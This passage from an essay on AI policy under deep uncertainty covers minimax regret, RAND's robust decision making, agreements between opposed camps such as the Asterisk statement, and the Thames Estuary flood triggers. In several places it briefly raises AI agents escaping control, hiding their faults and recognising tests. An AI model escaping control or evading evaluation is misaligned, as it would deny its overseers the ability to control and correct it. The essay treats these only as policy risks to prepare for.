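choose *a* to minimise max *R*(*a*, *f*) over all futures *f*

In the forest example, the rule eliminates Plan 1 but leaves a tie. Plan 3 has a slightly lower average regret (0.5), which counts in its favour if the four futures are equally likely. The government could also break the tie by comparing the plans' costs or how easy they are to carry out.

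Another approach is *satisficing*, which means looking for an option that is good enough. Planners set a limit *t* on the loss they can accept, then choose the option that stays within it in the most futures:

choose *a* to maximise the number of futures in which *L*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *t*

Satisficing is useful when there is an obvious standard to meet, such as a legal limit on pollution. Without one, the result can depend heavily on where someone sets *t*.

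### An invented example for AI policy

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can wait, build the capacity to test AI models and receive reports about them, or impose strict licensing. Progress in AI may be slow, fast but manageable, or fast and dangerous. Each loss includes the harm from AI and the cost of the policy, on a scale where 100 is the worst result in the table. Regret is in brackets.

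| Option | Slow | Fast, manageable | Fast, dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Build capacity | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| Strict licensing | 40 (40) | 25 (15) | 20 (0) | 40 |

Each option is best in one future. Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule selects it. A government that considered only the worst loss would choose licensing, which loses at most 40, compared with 50 for capacity and 100 for waiting. This worst-loss rule ignores the loss from licensing if AI turns out to be harmless. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that decisions based on the worst outcome are often too conservative.

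The table also shows how far people can disagree about the danger and still choose the same policy. Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous future, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two. The expected losses are:

- waiting: 10 + 90*p*
- capacity: 7.5 + 42.5*p*
- licensing: 32.5 − 12.5*p*

Capacity and licensing have equal expected losses when 55*p* = 25, or *p* is about 45%. Below that, capacity has the lowest expected loss of the three policies. Someone who puts the probability of the dangerous future at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% should therefore both support building capacity. They only have to agree that the probability is below 45%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was well below that threshold. However, a dangerous future could come without ending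 in catastrophe, so some of that group might give it a probability above 45%.

The equal split also affects which policy does better. A sceptic who thinks the dangerous future almost impossible and gives slow progress more than a two-thirds chance would do better to wait. For the sceptic, building capacity would cost at most 5 more than waiting. If the danger turned out to be real, however, waiting would cost 50 more than building capacity. The two sides could therefore strike a bargain, but the sceptic would be making a concession by agreeing to build capacity.

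Small changes to the table can change which policy comes out best. If testing and reporting do less good than assumed, and capacity's loss in the dangerous future rises from 50 to 70, its largest regret rises to 50 and licensing has the smallest maximum regret, at 40. The probability of the dangerous future above which licensing has the lower expected loss falls from 45% to 33%. Two officials might agree on how likely the danger is and still choose different policies, because one thinks testers could stop a dangerous system and the other does not.

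Doubts about licensing can matter just as much. Suppose companies evade the licences or move abroad, so that licensing's loss in the dangerous future is 60 instead of 20, and capacity's loss there is back at 50. Capacity would then be better than licensing in every future, and no value of *p* would justify choosing licensing over it.

An odder weakness of the minimax regret rule is that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result by adding one that nobody wants. If we add a complete ban on advanced AI to the original table, with losses of 90, 80 and 5, hardly anyone would choose it, since its largest regret is 90. But its low loss in the dangerous future raises capacity's regret there to 45, while licensing's largest regret stays at 40. Licensing now wins, although the losses for licensing and capacity have not changed.

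### A Californian water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan called for 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water but did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the results.

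The future climate was hard to predict even over a few decades. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that by 2030, summers would be between 0.1 and 2.1°C warmer, and that winter rain and snow could decrease by 19% or increase by 8%. RAND built a computer model of the region's water supply and ran it under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its goals. The agency counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than expected, including the cost of any shortages. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

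RAND had also tried four ordinary scenarios, described in Lempert's *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (2008). Each scenario combined a mild or harsh climate with success or failure in meeting the agency's goals. In the harsh climate, the region ran short of water in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them, which suggested that the agency should concentrate on meeting its goals.

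In the 200 runs, the plan was most likely to fail when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain that seeped into groundwater dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Lempert and colleagues write that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur. That is too reassuring, because according to the 2008 presentation the combination explained only 70% of the failures, leaving about 36 of the 120 unexplained.

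The analysts then compared the plan with several alternatives. They lacked good cost figures for some improvements, so they ranked the alternatives by how difficult each would be to carry out. The table shows four of them, easiest first.

| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | 120 |
| 2005 plan, reviewed every five years and changed if supplies fall short | about 30 |
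| Same reviews, with more recycling and water storage from the start | 25 |
| All the proposed improvements from the start | almost none |

The agency chose the third plan. Most of the gain came from checking every five years and responding to the results. The model assumes that future managers would respond, which is more plausible for a water agency than for a parliament.

The number of failures is more useful for comparing plans than as a probability, since all the plans faced the same 200 futures. Failing in 120 of them does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the number depends on which futures the analysts included and on the 20% limit.

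### Did the analysis change anyone's mind?

*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes four workshops that RAND held with the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. RAND surveyed the participants throughout. The first three workshops compared robust decision making with ordinary scenarios and with probability forecasts. Participants strongly agreed that the results of robust decision making were useful for planning, but only somewhat agreed that ordinary scenarios were. However, they strongly disagreed that robust decision making would be easy to explain to decision-makers.

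After the fourth workshop, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than they had thought before, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. But 75% had become more confident that the agency's planners could deal with the effects, and support for making improvements soon also rose. Lempert concludes that people should hear about a danger together with what they can do about it.

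These results are encouraging but limited. RAND developed the method, ran the workshops and asked the questions. The final survey recorded how participants' views changed but had no comparison group, so another kind of workshop might have changed them as much. Participants may also have thought bad outcomes were more likely because they mistook the share of futures that ended in failure for a probability. Lempert and colleagues and Kalra and colleagues both say that the analysis helped the agency build support among its customers, including people who doubted climate change. A government would need that kind of agreement on AI, but the survey did not measure it.

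### Predicting a future Congress

Politicians' behaviour is harder to model than pipes and rainfall, but a RAND analysis of terrorism insurance shows that robust decision making can also deal with unpredictable human behaviour. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew the programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers, and wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money.

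The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that many people found this assumption unrealistic. RAND instead varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay from 0 to 100%, and ran a model under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors.

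Only two of the factors made much difference: how much a future Congress would pay, and how likely an attack was to cause more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 2001. The programme saved taxpayers money over most of the range. The two agencies had reached the opposite conclusion by making almost the only assumption about Congress that led to it.

Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they do not show that it changed any votes, and insurers and property owners had their own reasons to want renewal. The more useful result for AI policy is that the analysts didn't have to predict what Congress would do, because they could show that the answer was the same for almost anything it might do.

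### How far the method has reached AI

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision making analysis of a policy on advanced AI. RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal protection, but not AI, among the areas where it uses the method.

Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures inside one company, and that nobody has tested how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In one example, a model escapes but turns out to be unable to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Mengesha recommends using robust decision making to stress-test policies in hundreds of futures, though the paper does not simulate any policies. It also proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their planned responses to the same set of scenarios. People who disagree about how likely an escape is can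 still tell one another how they would respond to it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look for measures that would help no matter how AI develops. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race or slowing it down, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. An official could test any proposal against these goals, but would still have to judge which measures meet them.

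The nearest thing to such a simulation is *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which tests a rule for how much authority a single organisation should give to an AI system. In simulations with degraded, noisy, improving and reliable AI, the rule reduced the system's authority when evidence about its behaviour worsened and could raise it again when the evidence improved. An organisation could use the rule without knowing in advance how good its AI would be. But the researchers chose how the simulated AI would behave, and the study does not cover rival companies, lobbying or an AI that hides its faults.

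A larger study could build on the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios. The scores the office gave them allow 15,625 combinations, and it turned five of these into stories. A computer could test a policy in all 15,625 combinations, including futures where very capable AI spreads slowly, if someone could write rules for how the policy would perform in each.

### What stands in the way

Writing those rules is the main difficulty. The water analysts knew roughly how rain fills a reservoir and had decades of records to check their model against. There is no accepted equation for how much a licence would reduce the chance that an AI agent escapes. Analysts could enter a range of guesses, from a large reduction to a small increase, but with enough guesses every policy would succeed in some futures and fail in others. The results might still show which guess matters most, as they did for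 terrorism insurance, and researchers could then study it.

Analysts can compare policies across several models instead of choosing one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policies, using competing models of the climate and the economy. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but not across the models, because experts have no strong consensus on how likely each one is to be right. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, which, as the title indicates, leads to faster emissions cuts. An AI study could similarly test a policy in one model built by forecasters who expect a fast takeoff and another built by people who expect AI to spread slowly, so that each camp would at least recognise its own view in the results.

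Using several models does not guarantee that one of them is right. Kalra and colleagues warn that climate models probably share some errors because they rely on the same knowledge and similar methods, so planners should also test futures outside the models' range. Models of AI development might share errors too, for example if modelers all assume that companies tell the truth about what their systems can do.

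People also disagree about what counts as success. A policy may save lives but slow growth, or make AI safer but leave it in the hands of two companies. Kalra and colleagues suggest reporting each result separately, so that nobody has to agree beforehand on what a life is worth. When American and Canadian officials reviewed the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior, they asked boating, shipping, hydroelectric and environmental groups what water levels each would find unacceptable. They could then compare plans by how often each produced such levels. AI companies, unions, security agencies and civil rights groups could set limits in the same way. But a group might set its limit so strictly that only its favourite policy passes, and if no policy met every limit, officials would still have to decide whose to break.

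The analysis will leave out some futures. In the comments on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, a reader objected that the choice of futures is arbitrary. The author accepted the objection but replied that researchers have methods for finding relevant scenarios, and that using them is better than current practice. The author also thought it would be counterproductive to concentrate on wildly unrealistic worst cases. That advice is sensible for floods, but many arguments about AI are over which worst cases are unrealistic. If one side excludes the loss of human control from the simulations, or the other insists on including it in half of the runs, the dispute about assumptions becomes a dispute about which futures to simulate.

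### Lempert's case and its critics

Robert Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, thinks the present pace of change makes it more necessary. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that after 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity, some kind of social transformation is inevitable, and that it is certain to surprise both experts and officials. Experts who offer predictions under these conditions can lose the public's trust and make good decisions harder. Lempert would have them use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with officials and the public. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he writes that society needs experts more than ever because unaided intuition will fail.

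The argument is strongest where people are already stuck in a dispute over forecasts, as they are on AI. It is less clear that robust decision making would restore trust. Members of the public who distrust one computer prediction may not be reassured by thousands, particularly if the workshop participants were right that the results are hard to explain.

Critics can also object that the method only postpones the argument about probability. Once analysts have found the conditions in which a plan fails, someone has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. Kalra and colleagues accept this, but consider it a much better debate than one about the future in general. The invented example partly supports them, since it is easier to judge whether the danger is above 45% than to estimate exactly how likely it is. But people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold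 will still disagree about the policy.

The method also doesn't always give one answer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that none of the usual methods for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a robust and unique solution. Minimax regret, worst-case loss and satisficing can each favour a different option, so an official could try all three and report the most convenient result. The parties could prevent this by choosing a rule before they see the results.

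Choosing a robust policy also means giving up some potential gains. Kalra and colleagues compare a crop that gives a steady yield in any weather with one that yields more in normal years but fails in the rest. A farmer with savings or insurance may do better with the riskier crop, while a farmer whom one bad harvest would ruin should plant the steady one. For AI, the choice depends on whether society could recover from a mistake. People who think it could, as Narayanan and Kapoor generally do, have much less reason to give up growth for protection against the worst futures than people who fear a permanent loss of control.

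## Which measures have people with opposed views of AI agreed on?

People can support the same measure for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Two judges may both rule for a tenant, one because the lease was unfair and the other because the landlord broke a promise, without settling which principle matters more. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in a similar way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with fiercely opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

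Analysts who practice robust decision making use a computer model to search for measures that people with opposed views can agree on. AI policy mostly lacks such models, but people who disagree about AI have agreed on some measures by talking to one another.

### When to leave the reasons open

Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that researchers who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term risks should use incompletely theorized agreements to work together. They set two conditions. The disagreement has to be hard to resolve, either because nobody expects a decisive answer soon or because people lack the time to argue it out. Both sides also have to urgently want to deal with the same practical problem.

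AI policy seems to meet the first condition, since eight weeks of debate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed either side's views. The second condition, urgency, is easier to dispute, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume it. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could reply that there is plenty of time to settle the disagreement, but might still want quick action on cyberattacks.

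Their case for cooperation rests partly on history. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American scientists opposed missile defences because they thought the systems would destabilise nuclear deterrence. They agreed on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with US officials and Soviet scientists, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost a chance to influence policy. These examples are suggestive, but the superpowers had their own reasons to limit missile defences, including the expense.

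Stix and Maas suggest four areas where both groups could agree: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on the use of AI to manipulate people. Two supporters of limits on manipulation could vote for the same privacy law for different reasons. One might be worried about surveillance and advertising today, while the other might fear that a future government will use AI to make its own values permanent.

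These agreements can break down without warning because nobody has worked out how far they extend. Two groups might both support caution in publishing research, then discover when a dangerous model appears that only one of them wants a ban. A quick agreement on one policy can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy.

Stix and Maas consider agreement on a vague principle the worst result. A statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. People who settle for such a statement stop arguing about their principles but get no usable policy in return.

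People can reach an incompletely theorized agreement without the scientific consensus that Bommasani wants AI researchers to build, but the agreement doesn't help them learn who is right. No established process for building that consensus existed in 2025.

### Transparency, from joint proposal to state law

In 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo jointly proposed transparency requirements for leading AI developers, although they disagree about AI's future. Kokotajlo went on to lead the work on *AI 2027*, while Ball has warned that American states may regulate AI too much. Transparency lets outsiders see what companies are building, which matters to people who fear a secret leap in AI capabilities. People who fear excessive regulation can also prefer it to licensing, because companies can still release their work without asking permission.

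California's 2025 expert report also favoured transparency, and the law that followed, SB 53, is much milder than the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for them to meet. Its usual 15-day deadline for reporting an incident lets officials learn from failures, but a team trying to contain an escaped agent would need to know much sooner.

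New York followed with its own law on leading developers, the RAISE Act. States had room to act because the federal government had imposed few duties. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives federal agencies tasks but sets no binding obligations for developers, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous AI systems fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework remained in place after the change of president, but it is voluntary. A state disclosure rule can partly fill the gap because people everywhere can read a safety plan that a company publishes for California.

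The people who agreed on transparency did not settle whether Congress or the states should require it. Ball, in his newsletter, and Republicans in Congress have called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but before the November elections it looked unlikely to pass the Senate. A federal law with a disclosure rule could cover every large developer at once, but an override without such a rule would remove the duty to disclose altogether.

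### The joint statement by the *AI 2027* authors and their critics

The most surprising agreement appeared in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, working from a first draft by the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

The two camps had not moved closer in their general outlook. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic" because the group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

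People with opposed views of AI agree about much of the near future. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several of them were surprised to find no strongly held disagreement about the next few years. They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They agreed that the results would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade, and all of them thought it would probably not arrive before 2029.

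On policy, the Asterisk statement supports:

- research on aligning AI with people's values, along with other safeguards in case that research fails
- keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own, such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- technical experts in government who can follow the industry
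- wider use of AI in the economy
- a watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

The two camps support the last item for different reasons. *AI 2027* predicts that AI that automates AI research will cause an explosion in capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent one. But they accept that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, and they think openness about AI development is useful anyway.

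This agreement might still break down. Kapoor and Narayanan regard alignment as helpful but expect other controls to provide much of the safety. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect those controls to fail against AI far more capable than people, so they think strong AGI is safe only if researchers solve alignment. Both camps can support a research programme today, but they might divide its budget very differently. They could also disagree about critical systems, because Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it may make sense to hand AI important decisions once developers can show rigorously that it is safe.

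Their shared view of the near future is also less secure than it was. When the statement came out, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. A year later, their group expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027. That milestone comes before strong AGI, so the forecasts do not conflict. However, the two camps' predictions may soon diverge.

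### Comparing the lists

Other groups have listed measures that governments could adopt without first settling the argument over forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call theirs "robust-across-scenarios" investments, which include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. They distinguish these from measures that depend on a particular timeline. Aggressive near-term safety requirements, for example, make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it is not.

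The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants disagreed about timelines and the meaning of AGI but broadly supported "no-regrets" preparation. Many doubted the case for a "Manhattan Project for AI", since private companies do most of the work and much of it is public. The Federation drew up six policy options from the discussion. One is a government-wide hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would combine intelligence and plan for emergencies but not direct AI development.

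In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six types of U.S. strategy and end with several no-regret steps as a foundation for any of them. They argue that plans focused on the technology itself overlook the wider economic and political changes AI may bring.

The table compares three of the lists. It includes recommendations that Sarma and colleagues make outside their "robust" category.

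| Measure | Sarma and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Asterisk statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent testing | Yes, with regularly renewed tests | Yes | Yes, during and after training |
| Tracking what AI can do | Yes | Yes, with agreed warning signs | Yes, including how widely people use it |
| Information from companies | Standard measures of how much AI research AI does | Trusted channels to the government | Compulsory disclosure, much of it public |
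| Safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis planning | Yes | Yes, with regular exercises | Not listed |
| International coordination | Yes | Yes, mainly with allies | Not listed |
| Support for innovation or wider use | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

All three include expertise, testing, tracking and safety research. They also call for more information from AI companies, but disagree about who should receive it. The Federation suggests secure channels where companies can report problems without fear of unclear or punitive responses. The Asterisk article calls for information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach the public quickly. A company could welcome the first arrangement but lobby against the second.

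The lists are not independent. Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for their comments, and RAND experts took part in the Federation's meeting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded that meeting, and the two members of Congress whom the Federation names are Democrats. The Federation also notes that individual participants do not necessarily endorse its options. The Asterisk statement is better evidence of agreement between opponents, because the people who signed it had argued against each other in public.

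### Is any measure really "no-regret"?

A no-regret measure is supposed to be worth its cost in every future considered. But if AI progress stalls, a government that hired 200 testers would have done better to spend some of the money on something else. "Low regret", the term used in Britain's 2024 scenarios, is therefore more accurate. The Federation's participants used "no-regrets" more loosely, to mean preparation that does not require a confident prediction. The six options do not include cost estimates.

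A fairer test is to ask whether a measure costs little if AI develops slowly and achieves enough if it becomes dangerous.

| Measure | Cost if AI develops slowly | Benefit if AI becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hire government testers | Salaries for scarce specialists, who can still test ordinary products | They find some dangers, but need legal powers to stop a release |
| Require companies to disclose safety practices | Paperwork, which is hardest on small firms | Early warning, if the company knows about the danger |
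| Hold crisis exercises | Some officials' time | Faster decisions, if the necessary powers and equipment exist |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems | Little for nuclear weapons, but a lot if the rule covers most hospital or power-grid software | Fewer ways for a faulty system to do damage, though an escaped agent could still break in |
| Encourage wider use of AI | Little, and workers may become more productive | Defenders get better tools, but society depends more on systems it may not control |

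Testers, disclosure and exercises pass the cost half of the test as long as governments keep them modest. They do less well on the other half because each depends on something else being in place. The Asterisk article acknowledges a further weakness in disclosure. It predicts that AI systems will go on having faults that evaluations often miss, so an honest company could publish a reassuring report about a dangerous model.

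Both camps support encouraging wider use of AI, but of the measures they agree on, it is the hardest to defend as worthwhile whichever camp is right. The Asterisk article adds that its authors do not want to push AI into everything as fast as possible. A government would be closer to what they agreed if it adopted AI slowly where failures would be hard to reverse and faster elsewhere.

The size of a measure matters as much as its type. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They point out that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The downsides of caution are also easy to miss, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A testing office with 50 staff may therefore be a low-regret measure even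 if one with 5,000 is not.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a different case for resilience, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson argues that AI agents will add to that complexity and act faster than people can respond. A country that wins the race to advanced AI could lose its lead if accidents cancel out the benefits, while a more careful rival gains more over time.

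This gives people who mainly want to beat China a reason to support safety measures. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, because they think it would make conflict over AI less likely. In Jackson's better futures, resilience mostly protects profits and market position, while in the worse ones the survival of a company or even a country may depend on it. But Jackson assumes that advanced AI brings large benefits in all four futures, so they don't show whether spending on resilience would be worthwhile if AI disappointed. Backup power and better cyber defences would probably still be worthwhile, because they also help against storms and ordinary criminals.

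### Does agreement favour weak measures?

If either side can reject a measure, those they agree on will tend to be ones that neither side minds much. The Asterisk statement does not include licensing of powerful models, restrictions on open-weight releases or a treaty with China to slow development. The AI Futures Project recommends such a treaty in *AI 2040*, and Kapoor and Narayanan have argued against restricting open models. If *AI 2027* is right about the danger, the statement may leave out the measures that matter most.

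The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is a recent example of a weak agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that wants to avoid outside testing can decide that it is not appropriate. Despite the mild terms, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could still be useful, particularly if a signatory's model escapes and other companies need to look for it on their own machines.

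Broad statements of purpose have a similar problem. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that society. Few people would object to either, but someone who wants to deny China advanced chips and someone who wants to trade with it could both claim to be promoting stability. Predd and colleagues hope to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies, and their success will depend on whether people still agree once those strategies exist.

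The best reply to the criticism is that modest measures make stronger ones possible. A government that already has trained testers can enforce a strict law soon after passing it. This reply is convincing for testing offices and reporting systems, which build skills and collect information, but much less so for a declaration that does neither.

It also depends on having enough time. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready when governments needed them. They conclude that governments should begin immediately, starting with what they can do quickly.

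People worried about AI may accept a testing office because it could later support a licensing system, and sceptics may oppose it for the same reason. Ball had a similar fear about the classified testing of models under Trump's June 2026 order. Supporters of an office could reassure sceptics by limiting its legal powers, but each limit would make it less useful to the people who most fear a catastrophe.

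European experts also expect difficulty in achieving the policies they most want. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds designed to find the range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it. Of the 203 people invited, 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives responded in mid-2024. In the first round, participants rated how desirable and how likely various developments were.

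The widest reported gap between what experts wanted and what they expected was on global governance. Of the experts who answered, 86% thought it desirable to have robust international treaties or institutions for AI by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. They also considered new forms of citizen participation, such as citizens' panels, more desirable than likely. Opinion was more divided on severe restrictions on larger AI models for safety reasons, which 48% wanted and 46% thought unlikely within the next few years.

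About 22 people answered each of these questions, so 28% is six experts. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies would accept. The experts may also be too pessimistic, since nobody yet knows which of these policies governments will adopt by 2030. Still, the results match the joint statements, in which binding international limits attract strong supporters but rarely make the final list.

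In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. The experts put enforcement first, and 84% rated adequate funding and staff for the EU's AI Office and national authorities as important. Only half rated national "sandboxes" for testing AI under supervision as important. Several commented that the law's success would depend more on competent officials than on its wording. A government can hire those officials without anyone changing their forecast, though it still needs the funding to do so.

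## Can governments agree now on what to do later?

People with opposed views of AI agree mainly on modest measures, but they may be able to agree on what would make a stronger measure necessary. For example, someone who doubts that AI will ever help an amateur build a biological weapon loses little by promising to restrict any model that can. Such an agreement could set a *trigger*, which is an observable event or threshold, chosen in advance, at which a government reviews or changes its policy.

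### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has planned London's flood defences around triggers since 2012. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates, including the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that operators close against storm tides. When the agency wrote the plan, nobody could say how far the sea would rise this century. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) says the plan assumes a rise of 90 cm by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres.

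Building for 2.7 metres at once could waste billions of pounds, while building for 90 cm could leave London exposed. *Adaptive planning* separates the work a city needs now from the work that can wait for a signal. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency and its partners will maintain the existing defences until 2035, plan upgrades and work out how higher walls can fit into the riverside. They are holding the largest works in reserve. They could strengthen the barrier, add land that stores floodwater, build a new barrier downstream, or build one with locks for ships. Keeping these choices open is itself valuable, as with other real options.

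The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. Some indicators have exact thresholds. The fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for raising the defences downstream of the barrier. They must be raised once the agency estimates that a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year would exceed 5.24 metres above the national reference level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary.

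To turn a threshold into a date, planners project when the indicator will reach it, then subtract the time they need for planning and construction, as *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* sets out. Suppose a wall can cope with another 18 cm of sea level rise. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, the wall would be high enough for 50 years, and if raising it takes 15 years, the decision can wait 35 years. If the rate increases to 9 mm a year, the wall will be high enough for only 20 years, and the decision will be due in five. The agency also keeps the planned heights and changes the dates.

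It first did so in 2023, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

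The agency also found that it needed 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work, rather than the five it had allowed. To meet the 2040 deadline, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030.

The barrier may wear out before 2070. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials at the agency thought it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it has closed more often and is deteriorating faster than they expected. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, gives the officials' cost estimate of at least £20 billion and says construction could take up to 30 years. If it takes that long, officials would have to decide by 2030 to have a new barrier in 2060, and would have had to decide by 2020 to have one in 2050. Monitoring can show officials that a decision is due, but nobody has yet settled how to pay for the replacement.

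### Why AI is harder to monitor than the sea

Sea level changes slowly and can be measured with a gauge. At Southend, it rose about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018. AI test scores can change far faster. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In November 2026, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A review every five years could have missed the whole change. Sarma and colleagues think even annual reviews would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

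Engineers also know what a given water level would do to a wall of a given height, but nobody knows what score on which test would mean that an AI agent could escape. AI models can recognise tests, and developers can train them on similar problems, whereas measuring the sea does not change it. Governments depend on AI companies for most of what they know about unreleased models, while the Environment Agency can read the gauges itself.

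### If-then commitments

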